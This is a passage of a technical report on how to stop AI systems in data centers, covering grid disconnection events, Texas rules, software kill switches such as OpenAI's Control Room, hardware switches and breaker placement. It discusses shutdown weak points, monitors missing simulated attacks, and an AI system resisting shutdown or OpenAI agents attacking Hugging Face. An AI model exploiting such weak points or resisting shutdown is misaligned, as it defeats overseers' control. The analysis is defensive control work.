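Some AI developers can't get a large enough grid connection soon enough, so they build their own power supply. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis has gas turbines, and the company added batteries to smooth swings in demand, according to an unnamed source quoted in Malik's *AI data centres' volatile power demand strains equipment, threatens grids*. In West Texas, the developer Joulent is planning a 2.67-gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) campus with the oil and gas company Chevron. Joulent's chief executive told Malik that engineers have to design the generation, storage, controls and grid connection together, and that this had delayed the first power delivery from 2027 to 2028.

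At such a site, the grid may only supplement or back up the turbines, so opening the utility's breaker might change nothing. Gas turbines also don't depend on a tank of fuel that could run out, because a pipeline supplies them continuously. To stop the computers, the operator would have to disconnect the batteries and either shut down the turbines or open the breakers between them and the data halls.

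Those batteries can be far larger than a UPS. A battery that delivers 100 MW for four hours stores 400 MWh, 48 times as much as the five-minute UPS in the example above. Operators may buy them to protect machinery from swings in power demand rather than as backup. Malik reports that a 1 GW site can draw 1.5 GW for a split second, and that swings like this have cracked turbines and broken the cranks of gas engines.

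### The July 2024 disconnection in Northern Virginia

Large numbers of data centers in Northern Virginia left the grid together in July 2024, February 2025 and July 2026. Each time, the data centers' own controls, rather than the utility, disconnected them in response to trouble on a transmission line.

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which diverts surges to earth, failed on a 230 kV line. The utility's breakers opened to isolate the fault, then closed again automatically. Utilities set breakers to reclose because many faults, such as a branch touching a wire, clear by themselves. This one didn't, so each attempt to reconnect caused another fault.

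NERC reported six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting between 42 and 66 milliseconds. The voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. A UPS can carry servers through a dip that short and then return them to the grid. But many of the data centers also had controls that typically moved the whole load to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until somebody reconnected it by hand.

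At the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. In total, the grid lost about 1,500 MW of load, all of it from data centers. The grid's frequency rose from 60 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks, which support the voltage, to bring it down.

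A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025. The first event involved about 70 data centers and the second 40, according to a Wall Street Journal report reproduced by alchristie in *The Tail Wagging the Dog*. Mike Bryson, a senior vice president at the regional grid operator, PJM Interconnection, told the newspaper that neither had caused an emergency, but he worried about a loss of 3,000 or 5,000 MW.

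### The July 2026 disconnection

The answer came on July 22, 2026. At 7:56 a.m., a wire pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it at the end of a 230 kV line in Ashburn, outside Washington. Slides from PJM and the local utility, Dominion Energy, published as Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, give the apparent cause as overheating from badly tightened bolts. They also give the sequence:

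| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line opens, recloses at once and opens again |
| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | The breakers at each end reclose onto the fault and open |
| 7:56:33 | Data centers drawing 2,970 MW leave the grid |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | The breakers reclose onto the fault once more and lock open |
| 7:57:40 | Data centers drawing another 1,099 MW leave the grid |

Some reports, including Scott's *The Grid Just Told Data Centers It Might Pull the Plug*, gave the loss as 3.1 GW in about 30 seconds. That is close to the first wave of load, which disconnected 24 seconds after the line first opened. Including the second wave, the grid operators put the total at about 3.8 GW, the largest such loss PJM had experienced.

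The preliminary figures are not fully consistent. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but demand fell by 3,779 MW across PJM and by 3,869 MW in Dominion's area. Some load may have returned between the waves. PJM had also recorded the full 3,779 MW drop by 7:56:45, almost a minute before the time Dominion gave for the second wave.

The cause of the second wave is also uncertain. PJM says the first wave removed so much demand that the voltage rose, causing more data centers to switch to backup power. But the line had reclosed onto the fault twice in the 15 seconds before the second wave, so further voltage dips may have contributed. The first wave came just after a series of dips, which would fit the controls that count voltage dips, found by NERC in 2024, though PJM and Dominion had attributed it only to a general sensitivity to voltage.

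The frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz. PJM told power plants to reduce their output and brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, less than the 30 minutes the rules allow. Protective equipment and operators disconnected capacitor banks and connected reactors to lower the voltage. The data centers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

These events are the best available evidence of how a utility's disconnection would affect the computers. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that backup power has kept data centers running in recent events of this kind. The 2024 event is a stronger test of generators than the 2026 one because most of the load stayed on them for hours. None of the events shows how AI halls without backup power for their GPUs would have fared.

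In 2026, according to Wharton, one data center fed current back into the fault three times. People who work on the lines therefore can't rely on an open breaker at the utility's end as proof that a line is dead, because a customer's equipment can energize it from the other end.

### How losing a large customer disturbs the grid

Engineers call the sudden loss of a large consumer a load rejection. At first, steam, gas and water keep driving the power plants' turbines as hard as before, but the generators have less demand to supply. The surplus energy makes the turbines and generators spin faster, which raises the grid's frequency.

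This happens more slowly when the rotating machines are heavier, because their combined inertia sets the initial rate of change. *Inertia* (2018), a paper by ERCOT, the operator of most of the Texas grid, explains this for the opposite case, in which a power plant fails. Engineers describe inertia with a constant, *H*, the number of seconds for which the energy in the rotating machines could supply their full rated output. A grid with generating capacity *S* therefore stores *HS* of energy at its normal frequency, *f*₀.

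Because the energy of a rotating mass grows with the square of its speed, the stored energy at any other frequency *f* is

*E* = *HS* × (*f*/*f*₀)²

If the grid loses a load of Δ*P*, the stored energy grows at the rate Δ*P*. Differentiating the equation and setting *f* close to *f*₀ gives

d*f*/d*t* = *f*₀ × Δ*P*/(2*HS*)

If a 60 GW system with *H* = 4 seconds loses a 1 GW data center, its frequency starts to rise at 60 × 1/(2 × 4 × 60), or 0.125 Hz per second. If it lost 3.8 GW at once, the rate would be about 0.48 Hz per second.

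PJM's frequency rose by much less because PJM belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, a synchronized grid that covers most of eastern North America. If that grid had 400 GW of generators running with the same inertia constant, instantly losing 3.8 GW of demand would raise the frequency by only about 0.07 Hz per second. A loss that PJM recovered from in nine minutes could be much more serious in Texas, which has its own, smaller grid.

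The equation gives only the initial rate. Within seconds, automatic controls on the turbines reduce the flow of steam, fuel or water, and the rise slows and stops. But a plant already running at its minimum output can't go lower. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) lists the system's inertia and the capacity available to reduce output as factors in how large a loss of demand the Texas grid can withstand. Inertia tends to be low when wind and solar supply much of the power, because they connect through electronics instead of heavy rotating machines.

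A load rejection can also overload transmission lines. If a region's data centers suddenly disconnect, the power they were using has to leave the region on lines that may already be near their limits. ERCOT has lowered the limits on some groups of lines to leave room for this power, according to *Engaging with Large Loads* by ESIG, a group that studies how to run power systems. The lower limits restrict the output of power plants in the region every day, in case a loss occurs.

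An emergency power-off button that stops 1 GW of computers would cause the same load rejection on the grid as a utility breaker that leaves them running on backup generators. If there is time, the operator can warn the grid's control room and disconnect in steps. Ten steps of 100 MW, with power plants reducing output between them, would each raise the grid's frequency a tenth as fast as disconnecting 1 GW at once. Reconnecting the site also endangers the grid, and NERC recommends that utilities agree with large customers on how fast they may reconnect.

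The same physics can stop a site that generates its own power. Suppose a campus uses 120 MW, with 100 MW from its own generator and 20 MW from the grid. When the utility opens its breaker, the generator is suddenly overloaded and slows down. *MIL-HDBK-1003/7*, a US military handbook, includes an example with the same generator capacity and load, and an inertia constant of 4 seconds. By its formula, the frequency would begin to fall at about 1.3 Hz per second. Unless a battery supplied the missing power or the site shed some load within a second or two, protective relays would probably disconnect the generator, leaving the computers on whatever batteries they had. Cutting the grid connection could therefore black out such a site, but only if its designers had not prepared for losing the grid.

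### Rules to keep data centers connected

Grid operators want data centers to stop disconnecting because of brief faults and to provide what they call ride-through, which means that the customer keeps drawing power during a short dip or resumes soon after it. Emanuel Bernabeu, chair of PJM's operating committee, said that the utility's equipment had cleared the 2026 fault normally and that the data centers "should not disconnect from the grid."

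Data center designers chose sensitive settings because, as Savalia puts it in Power Magazine, "a transfer to battery costs nothing and a dropped rack costs everything." That was true for each building when data centers were too small to noticeably affect the grid. Operators then copied the designs across many campuses, so thousands of devices now respond to the same dip at once. Savalia wants the industry to abandon the controls that count dips, but he admits that staying on grid power during a dip lets the disturbance reach further into the building, and that some existing equipment can't do it.

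Texas approved ride-through requirements in July 2026, and they took effect on August 1. In November, Cooper (2026) wrote in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first facilities built to the standard were about to start operating. He has a commercial interest in such rules because he runs ON.energy, which sells battery systems for ride-through. For the rest of the country, federal regulators ordered NERC to submit a first set of standards for data centers by the end of 2026. PJM expects ride-through requirements to follow later, in 2027.

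These rules cover dips and other short disturbances. A data center that rides through a 60-millisecond fault will still switch to its generators if the utility opens a breaker and leaves it open.

### What Texas Senate Bill 6 requires

Texas has gone further and passed a law, Senate Bill 6 (2025), on disconnecting large customers when electricity runs short. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) describes three separate arrangements in the law.

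The first is compulsory and applies during firm load shed, when a shortage forces utilities to cut off customers who expect an uninterrupted supply. For each customer that connects at transmission voltage after December 31, 2025, the utility must have a protocol that allows the load "to be curtailed during firm load shed", according to the statute's text in Counsel Stack's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2026). The protocol includes installing any necessary equipment before the customer connects. The utility must also consult the customer, as far as feasible, to coordinate the reduction. Critical industrial customers and critical natural gas facilities are exempt.

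The second covers large customers with backup generators. It generally applies to new or expanded connections that bring a site above 75 MW, though the state's utility commission may set a lower threshold. Once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy on the market, it may have the utility order these customers to run their generators or reduce their load. The Texas Legislature defines these generators as those that can't export power to the grid and can together supply at least half of the site's demand.

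The third is voluntary. ERCOT must create a service that pays customers of at least 75 MW to reduce their demand in an emergency. It must give them at least 24 hours' notice. They must then stay at the lower level until the emergency ends or ERCOT can safely recall them.

The bill also covers new data centers that share a connection with an existing power plant. The commission can require the data center to use less power during certain events, or the plant to make its power available to the grid. This could leave the data center without its main supply, but it could still use its own backup power.

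Commentators have called the compulsory arrangement a "kill switch", which is misleading if it suggests that the computers shut down. The law is meant to protect households from blackouts by making large customers share in the cuts. A data center that switches to diesel relieves the grid as much as one that shuts down, and under the second arrangement running the generators is one of the two ways to comply.

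PJM has a similar procedure. On July 2, 2026, during a heat wave, it warned large customers in three areas that it might require them to be ready to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes, according to ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organization. In the end it didn't need them to.

A utility's meter measures only what a site takes from the grid, which is the site's total consumption minus what its own generators and batteries supply. For a site that uses 100 MW, the reading falls to zero whether the computers stop or keep running on 100 MW of diesel power. A grid operator can treat the two cases as equal, but anyone who wants to know whether an AI system has stopped needs to measure power on the servers' side of the batteries and generators.

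## Software shutdown compared with a physical cut

Operators can stop an AI system without physically cutting its power. A command can make a model stop answering, end a job or turn off a server while the neighboring machines keep working. But software has to carry out every such command, so this approach is weakest when the operator no longer trusts the software.

### Four levels of software shutdown

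The mildest shutdown makes the inference engine, the program that runs a trained model on the GPUs to produce output, refuse requests. The model stays in the GPUs' memory but produces nothing. Operators can also act on the software around a model. For example, MuleSoft's kill switch blocks an AI agent's credentials and lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account, according to Axios.

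A stronger command ends the whole job through the scheduler, the program that assigns work to a cluster's machines. Slurm and Kubernetes, both widely used schedulers, first send the job's programs a signal to exit, wait 30 seconds by default to let them save their work, and then end them by force.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has several such commands in its testing software. According to its *Control Channel*, staff can cancel a running task, pause it and resume it later, or drain it. Draining prevents new samples (individual test runs) from starting but lets those in progress finish. Pausing does the same by default, but staff can add an option that also holds the samples in progress. In an emergency, the samples in progress may be the dangerous ones, so staff need to know beforehand that a default pause lets them continue.

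Ending a job leaves the server's operating system running, along with any other jobs on the machine. To stop the machine, staff can use its baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the server's circuit board with its own network connection. The controller runs on standby power, so it can turn the server off even if the operating system has crashed. A graceful shutdown lets programs close properly, while a forced one removes power from the processors within seconds and erases their memory. The controller can also turn the server back on when it receives a command from anywhere on the management network.

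Some racks also have power strips with a relay for each outlet, which opens on a network command. This disconnects the electricity, including standby power, but software still operates the relay. A server with two power cords (A and B) stays on until the relays for both cords open. Racks that feed their trays from a shared busbar have no individual server outlets, so the nearest equivalent is each tray's hot-swap controller.

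One program can combine several of these levels. NVIDIA's Mission Control software links a cluster's management program, the servers' management controllers and the building management system, which controls power circuits and cooling valves (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA built the link to handle coolant leaks, where staff may need to stop jobs, isolate servers and switch off circuits together. Operators set the automatic response according to where the leak is and how many devices it affects, using templates that range from one device to a whole building. In a hall with this software, a command may therefore already be able to switch off a power circuit.

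### OpenAI's Control Room

On November 9, 2026, OpenAI announced a system that stops models by refusing their requests. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that tracks every research job using inference, including those that sample a model's output to train or evaluate it.

Before a job starts, its code registers with Control Room and receives a job ID. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026), registration also ties the job to an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to run. The job attaches its ID to every request for model output. Before fulfilling a request, the inference engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and it refuses the request if a person or a monitoring system has stopped the job. Stopping a job blocks output from every model it uses.

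OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write the job code themselves and change it often. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the company, in its post, called such code a poor place for a critical safeguard. The engines have fewer and more uniform paths to protect. A stop therefore works even if the job's code is faulty and wouldn't exit when told to.

A job can continue to make progress for up to 35 seconds after the instruction to stop it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes the company's explanation that the engines cache permissions to cope with the volume of traffic. Caching means keeping a recent answer and reusing it for a while. If 10,000 engines each handled 20 requests a second, checking every request separately would send Control Room 200,000 queries a second. If each engine served one job and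 renewed its permission every 35 seconds, Control Room would receive about 290 queries a second.

However, an engine can keep working on a permission it received just before the stop. If permissions last 35 seconds and engines renew them at random, independent times, a single engine runs for an average of 17.5 seconds after a stop. In a job that uses *n* engines, the last one stops after an average of 35 × *n*/(*n* + 1) seconds, which is 34.7 seconds for 100 engines. A large job would therefore nearly always take close to the full 35 seconds to stop. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

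In 35 seconds, 1,000 agents that each write 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second would produce 3.5 million tokens. They would also have plenty of time to complete a harmful step already under way, such as sending a file.

If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, the engines reject all requests until it works again, much as a fail-safe breaker opens when it loses its control signal. When OpenAI announced the system, this protection covered research on its most capable models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The Insider also reports that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

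Stopping a job in software leaves the computer running. The job's code keeps running and can keep requesting output, though the engines refuse the requests. The GPUs stay on with the model in their memory. If the model has already written and started an ordinary program, that program keeps running even after the engines refuse the model's next request, so staff would have to stop it through the scheduler or turn off the server.

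Control Room can also do little during pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from stored text, because a pre-training run doesn't depend on output from an inference engine. The system doesn't cover the models that OpenAI's customers use either. According to Raj, the company runs those on more centralized equipment that already has a way to take a model down.

The figures for Control Room come from OpenAI. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the company has published no independent test results, no count of the jobs it has stopped and no figures on false alarms. The design is credible, but outsiders can't yet tell how it performs when much of the cluster is misbehaving at once.

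### The time before anyone gives the order

The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the instruction, and the decision to send it can take much longer. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI's alerts in September 2026 still went to researchers and security engineers, who had to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Control Room's delay is about 2 percent of that half hour, so replacing it with a breaker that opens in a twentieth of a second would hardly shorten the total.

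OpenAI's stated goal is to shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. The Insider reports that a second model now monitors the training of all the company's most capable models and can signal Control Room to stop a job. This removes the half-hour delay but makes the shutdown depend on the monitor's accuracy.

Monitors still miss many attacks. Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each, and Axios reports that half of the attacks escaped detection in every trial. The monitor caught only 8 of the 40 every time. A faster shutdown, whether by software or by cutting a cable, doesn't help with an attack that nobody has noticed.

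### Richard Ho's case for kill switches in hardware

Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, argued in September 2025 that developers should build kill switches into hardware. He said that much safety work happens in software and assumes that the hardware is secure and that somebody can pull the plug. He wasn't willing to assume that, because he expected models to deceive the people running them. "The models are really devious," he said, in a remark that TechRadar used as the title of its article.

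Ho wanted switches inside AI clusters that could act in real time, not a power-off button on the wall or a cable cutter. He also wanted telemetry (continuous measurements from the equipment) to reveal abnormal behavior, and secure execution paths in the chips. Such a path is a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code, so other programs on the chip can't change what it does.

This would solve a problem with Control Room, which OpenAI announced 14 months later. The inference engine is a program, so its refusal is only as reliable as the operating system and servers beneath it. A protected circuit in the chip could halt the calculations even if an intruder controlled everything above it.

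A chip-level switch still contains software. It has to receive an order, check that the order is genuine and act on it, and engineers can make mistakes in any of those steps. If every GPU in a cluster has the same flaw, the switch fails in all of them at once. The switch is also harder to inspect than a breaker, because staff can see the gap in a cabinet where a breaker has been pulled out but can't see whether a chip has stopped calculating.

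Under a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, chips would need a valid authorization, or "operating license", to work at all. Withholding the license could then stop a cluster without relying on the hardware to carry out a shutdown command. Axios reports that versions of this technology exist but that, according to the think tank, they would need to be more resistant to sophisticated attempts to defeat them. Countries with access to such chips would also have to coordinate to ensure that all the most advanced ones had the mechanism.

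### Software, breakers and severing devices side by side

The table assumes that someone has already decided to act and that the physical cut is downstream of the batteries and generators.

| | Software shutdown | Circuit breaker | Severing device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to effect | Up to 35 seconds for Control Room; seconds for a forced server power-off | Tens of milliseconds | About 1 ms with an explosive charge; seconds with hydraulics |
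| Precision | One request, job, model or server | Everything on the circuit, from one rack to a campus | Everything the cut conductor supplies |
| Dependence on working software | Complete | None if a person opens it by hand or a button is wired directly to it | None if its trigger has its own wiring |
| Evidence preserved | Can keep memory, running programs and logs | Keeps saved files; memory is lost | Keeps saved files; memory is lost |
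| Reversibility | One command | Staff reclose it after checking the circuit | Staff must fit a new part or repair the cable |
| Testability | Staff can test it daily on real jobs | Repeatable, but a full test shuts down the hall | Each full test destroys the device |
| Cost of a false alarm | Usually one delayed job | An outage for everything on the circuit, plus lost training work | The same outage, plus a repair |

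The biggest advantage of software shutdown is precision. Just after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company paused its most capable models only in research runs that could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. It then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could safely restart. A breaker can't separate jobs by what they are allowed to do, so if a dangerous run shares a hall with 20 harmless ones, opening the hall's breakers stops all 21.

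Preserving evidence can matter as much as stopping the model. Cutting power erases a server's memory, which holds the running programs, their open network connections and any text the model was processing. Investigators may need this data to learn what the model did and whether it left anything behind. A software pause can preserve it long enough to copy, but leaving the server on also gives an intruder or a misbehaving program time to alter the records. An operator can reduce that risk by continuously copying the logs to a separate system that the servers can add to but can't edit. Those copies would also survive a power cut.

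The case for breakers and cable cutters is stronger when staff don't know what is running. A software stop needs a target, such as a job ID or a server's address. Staff can cut power to a rack without identifying the programs on it, and none of those programs can run without electricity.

### When a physical switch depends on software

A red power-off button may rely on the data center's computers even if it looks independent of them. This depends on what connects the button to the breaker.

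The most common weakness shared by software shutdown and a physical button is probably the network. If the button sends its signal through the same network switches as the cluster's other traffic, a fault in those switches can disable both the software commands and the button. Running a pair of wires directly from the button to the breaker's trip coil avoids this, as does having a person at the breaker to open it by hand.

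In October 2021, a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centers from one another and from the internet. The failure also disabled many of the tools engineers would normally have used to repair it. The company had to send people to the sites, where strict physical security slowed them down. An operator who relies on remote commands for an emergency stop could similarly lose access when it is needed, either through a failure or by cutting the site's outside links first. Staff who plan to isolate a network should therefore send the power-off commands beforehand or have somebody in the building.

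Shared credentials cause a different kind of failure. Many companies use one login service for nearly everything, which could include the scheduler, the management controllers and the building controls. If that service is down, nobody can log in to stop anything. An intruder who obtains an administrator's account may be able to cancel a stop at every level. Doors can have the same weakness, because someone with a key to the breaker room still can't reach the breaker if an electronic lock won't open.

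The building management system is the third thing to check. NVIDIA says links like the one in Mission Control must preserve the security boundaries between the computing and building systems. Without those boundaries, the program that manages the AI jobs and the program that operates the breakers could fail for the same reason. It is safer if the breakers report their position to the building system but accept no command from it to close, which would restore power.

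Even a small chance of a shared failure undoes much of the benefit of having two methods. Suppose the software stop fails in 5 percent of emergencies and the power cut in 2 percent, for unrelated reasons. Both then fail in 0.1 percent of emergencies (0.05 × 0.02). If there is also a 1 percent chance that one fault disables both, the total rises to about 1.1 percent, eleven times as high. The owner would then gain more by separating the two methods than by improving either one.

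An owner can run a planned test to check that the power-off button works without the data network, login service and building management system. Engineers disconnect the network, turn off the other two systems and press the button. If the trip signal still reaches every breaker, the button doesn't depend on them. If the hall has to stay on, engineers can first connect the breakers' trip circuits to indicators so that the test doesn't cut power. They should also confirm that nobody can reclose the breakers remotely once the systems are back.

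### Using the methods in sequence

Because the methods differ so much in what a mistake costs, an operator can justify using the cheap ones on weak evidence. Let *p* be the chance that an alarm is real, *L* the loss that a stop would prevent and *C* the cost of stopping for nothing. Stopping is worthwhile when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C*/(*L* + *C*)

If an incident would cost $100 million and pausing one job needlessly costs $10,000, the operator should pause the job whenever the chance of a real emergency is above about 1 in 10,000. If a needless power cut costs $2 million, the threshold for cutting power is about 1 in 50. If a severing device adds $3 million in repairs and lost time, the threshold rises to about 1 in 21. These costs are assumptions, but the thresholds stay in the same order whenever a pause is much cheaper than an outage.

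The formula also assumes that each method always works. If the software stop worked only half the time, its threshold would rise only to 1 in 5,000, so it would still be worth trying first.

In a sensible sequence, staff first refuse the model's requests and copy the evidence. They then cancel the job, force the servers off, and open the breakers, in that order. If someone might restore the power, they lock the breakers open or sever the conductor. Each step affects more equipment than the one before, and staff take it only after a check shows that the milder step hasn't worked.

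That check shouldn't rely on the software that carried out the stop. A power meter on the rack gives an independent reading. If a rack still draws nearly full power several minutes after a stop, something on it is still computing. A low reading is weaker evidence that everything has stopped, because a small program uses little power.

The main argument against a fixed sequence is that it takes time. If an AI system is working against the operator, every failed step reveals the shutdown attempt and gives the system longer to act. Staff can recover some of that time by preparing later steps in parallel. For example, someone can walk to the breaker room while a colleague sends the first command, and little effort is wasted if the command works. The operator can also set a time limit, after which the person in the breaker room opens the breaker unless the meter shows that the load has fallen.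 If the evidence already suggests that an intruder controls the management software, staff should go straight to the breaker, because the earlier steps depend on that software.

### Switches as targets

Every added switch gives somebody another way to cause an outage. An extortionist could threaten to use it, a rival could bribe an employee to press it, and a disgruntled worker could press it too. This objection is strongest for switches that are central, remote and hard to undo.

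Control Room is central and remote, so a person who gained the authority to stop jobs could halt much of OpenAI's research. But the stops would be easy to reverse, and disabling the service would cause an outage without releasing the models, because the engines refuse requests when they can't reach it. Licensed chips would give whoever issued the licenses much more power, since one organization's mistake or one stolen signing key could affect clusters in many countries.

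A button wired to the breakers in one hall adds much less risk. A saboteur would have to enter the building to use it, and anyone who can reach the electrical room could already open the breakers by hand. The button mainly makes sabotage faster and easier. A remotely triggered severing device is the hardest to justify given the risk of sabotage, because it would let someone far away cause damage that takes days to repair and has little advantage over a breaker that can't be reclosed remotely.

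Owners can match the safeguards to the harm misuse would do. One person should be able to pause a job, because a mistaken pause does little harm compared with what could happen while waiting for a second signature. Cutting power to a building might require two people unless someone's life is in immediate danger. Restarting should need separate approval from someone who can't be reached through the same account, so that a thief who gains the authority to stop a system can't also restart it.

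## Cutting power to a large AI training cluster

Suppose the AI racks at one site draw 1 GW. At 130 kW and 72 GPUs per rack, the site has about 7,700 racks and 550,000 GPUs, and one training run uses 100,000 of those GPUs. A designer can build the emergency stop around a few dozen large switches or thousands of small ones. That choice determines how much else loses power when somebody stops the run, and how much equipment staff have to maintain.

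### Counting the cut points

A feeder at 34.5 kV and 600 amperes carries about 36 MW (√3 × 34,500 × 600 watts). A busway at 415 volts and 4,000 amperes carries about 2.9 MW. Dividing 1 GW by these figures gives the number of devices at each level.

| Cut point | Power through each | Number at the site | GPUs supplied by each | Number supplying the 100,000-GPU run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder (34.5 kV, 600 A) | 36 MW | 28 | 20,000 | 5 |
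| Busway (415 V, 4,000 A) | 2.9 MW | 350 | 1,600 | 63 |
| Rack | 130 kW | 7,700 | 72 | 1,400 |

These counts leave out cooling and duplicate feeds, and assume that every conductor carries its full rated current. If the designer loads the conductors to 80 percent of that rating, the site needs 35 feeders and about 435 busways. Duplicating every feed would double these counts.

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. It has five buildings with four halls each, and every hall has three main switchboards of about 3 MW each, for a total of 60. A 1 GW site built the same way would have 400 switchboards, close to the 350 busways in the example. It would also have about 15,000 GPU racks, because Meta puts only 36 GPUs in each. Between the switchboards and the racks,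 Meta has panels rated at 197.5 kW, enough for about four racks, where a designer could also choose to cut power.

Opening the 28 feeders stops the GPUs only at a site without backup power. Cutting the busways stops them even at a site with backup power, unless the racks have their own batteries.

Using more breakers also raises the chance that at least one fails to open and leaves some hardware on. If each breaker had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, all 28 feeder breakers would open in about 97 percent of attempts and all 350 busway breakers in about 70 percent, but at least one of the 7,700 rack breakers would almost always fail. A failed rack breaker leaves only 72 GPUs running, compared with 20,000 for a failed feeder breaker. On average, 1 MW stays on wherever the designer puts the switches.

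That remaining megawatt matters little to a large training run, because the GPUs work in step and the run halts when some of them lose power. Software may restart the run on the GPUs that still have power, but the run will have lost most of its computing capacity. A finished model is harder to stop because, as Colgan and colleagues point out, running a model takes far less computing than training it. One rack may be enough.

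Small switches also take more work to maintain. If staff test each device once a year, they would test one feeder breaker every two weeks, one busway breaker a day, or 21 rack breakers a day. At an hour per test, testing the rack breakers would occupy about four people full time. If the racks used explosive severing devices with a ten-year life, staff would also replace 770 of them a year.

The devices that cut power can also open by mistake. If each does so once in 1,000 years, the 1,400 rack devices supplying the training run would interrupt it 1.4 times a year, and the five feeder breakers would interrupt it once in 200 years. Although rack switches are the most precise in an emergency, they would also interrupt a large run by mistake most often. Busway switches are a reasonable compromise for stopping a whole run, and an operator can add rack switches in the part of the site where it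 tests the models it trusts least.

### Finding the right breakers

To use a precise switch, staff need to know which breakers supply the suspect job. The scheduler may have spread 100,000 GPUs across far more than 63 busways. Meta's power-management program, Dimmer, already collects much of this information by combining readings from each power device with the scheduler's records of the jobs that device powers. An operator could regularly print or copy a map of which breakers supply which jobs, so that staff can still use it if the scheduler fails.

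Opening too few breakers may not stop the run, because staff can't rely on an overload to trip the ones they miss. In a hall with shared or duplicate feeds, the load can move to the remaining supplies and overload them, but breakers tolerate small overloads for a long time. Ardestani and colleagues say a panel may carry 10 percent too much current for 17 minutes, but trips after 60 seconds at 40 percent too much. The program Dimmer would make a trip even less likely. When a power device reaches about 97 percent of its limit, Dimmer lowers the power of the GPUs it supplies so that their jobs can continue.

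### The first seconds of a hard power cut

If staff disconnect all 63 busways supplying the run and any batteries in the racks, capacitors keep the servers on for a moment. In NVIDIA's GB300 racks, they cover interruptions of up to 60 milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026). The voltage then falls, the converters on the circuit boards switch off, and the GPUs stop in the middle of a calculation.

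The cluster's working memory holds each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away unless a circuit keeps refreshing it. After a power cut, most of the contents fade within seconds at normal operating temperatures. The training run loses its latest weights (the numbers that make up the model) and its optimizer state (the running averages the training program uses to adjust them).

When the power is cut, the capacitors run out before the cluster can save its training state. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Power Grids and AI Data Centers* (2026) cites Meta's figures for training Llama 3, a language model, on 16,000 GPUs. Each GPU had between 1 MB and 4 GB to save at a checkpoint, so the total could reach 64 terabytes. At 2 terabytes a second, saving that much would take 32 seconds, about 500 times as long as the capacitors last.

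Cutting power stops a model without deleting it, because solid-state drives and hard disks keep their data when the power is off. The last complete checkpoint survives, and anyone with access to the drives can load the model from it once power returns. If the cut interrupts a save, the new checkpoint is unusable, so good software keeps the previous one until the new one is complete.

If the coolant pumps share the servers' power supply, they stop too. They coast for a few seconds before the liquid around the chips stops flowing. By then the GPUs produce no new heat, and the metal and coolant can absorb what remains, so losing the pumps and servers together should do the chips little harm.

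### Why the pumps must not stop first

If the pumps stop while the GPUs are still running, the chips keep producing heat that nothing carries away. Computer Weekly's *Datacentre dive* describes racks that turn 140 or 150 kW of electricity into heat in a space the size of a refrigerator. Rich Whitmore told the publication that air cooling reaches its limit at about 700 watts per processor, a conclusion that benefits Motivair, the liquid-cooling company he heads. A GB200 can draw 1,200 watts, well above that limit.

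If the cooling pump stops while a GPU is still drawing 1,200 watts, the metal plate on the GPU could warm by roughly 3°C a second, or 30°C in ten seconds. This estimate assumes that the plate contains half a kilogram of copper and traps 50 grams of water, which together take about 400 joules to warm by 1°C. Coolant still moving through the pipes would slow the warming, and a lighter plate would speed it up.

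Cutting the cooling puts the hardware at risk. The GPUs' built-in protection usually shuts them off before they are damaged, but it depends on working sensors and firmware. Cutting the cooling also gives the operator no control over when the model stops.

An operator can accidentally stop the cooling pumps before the GPUs by cutting power at a switchboard that supplies both. Each of Meta's main switchboards, for example, has about 2.7 MW for computers and 300 kW for mechanical systems such as cooling. If the racks have batteries and the pumps don't, the GPUs keep running after the pumps stop. To avoid this, the designer can have the emergency circuit disconnect the rack batteries first and keep the pumps on a separate supply. Staff can then leave the coolant flowing for several minutes and turn off the pumps once an independent meter shows that the racks are off.

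### What the lost work costs

A hard power cut destroys everything a training run has computed since its last checkpoint. If the run saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and the cut comes at a random moment, the average loss is 15 minutes of computation. For 100,000 GPUs, that is 25,000 GPU-hours.

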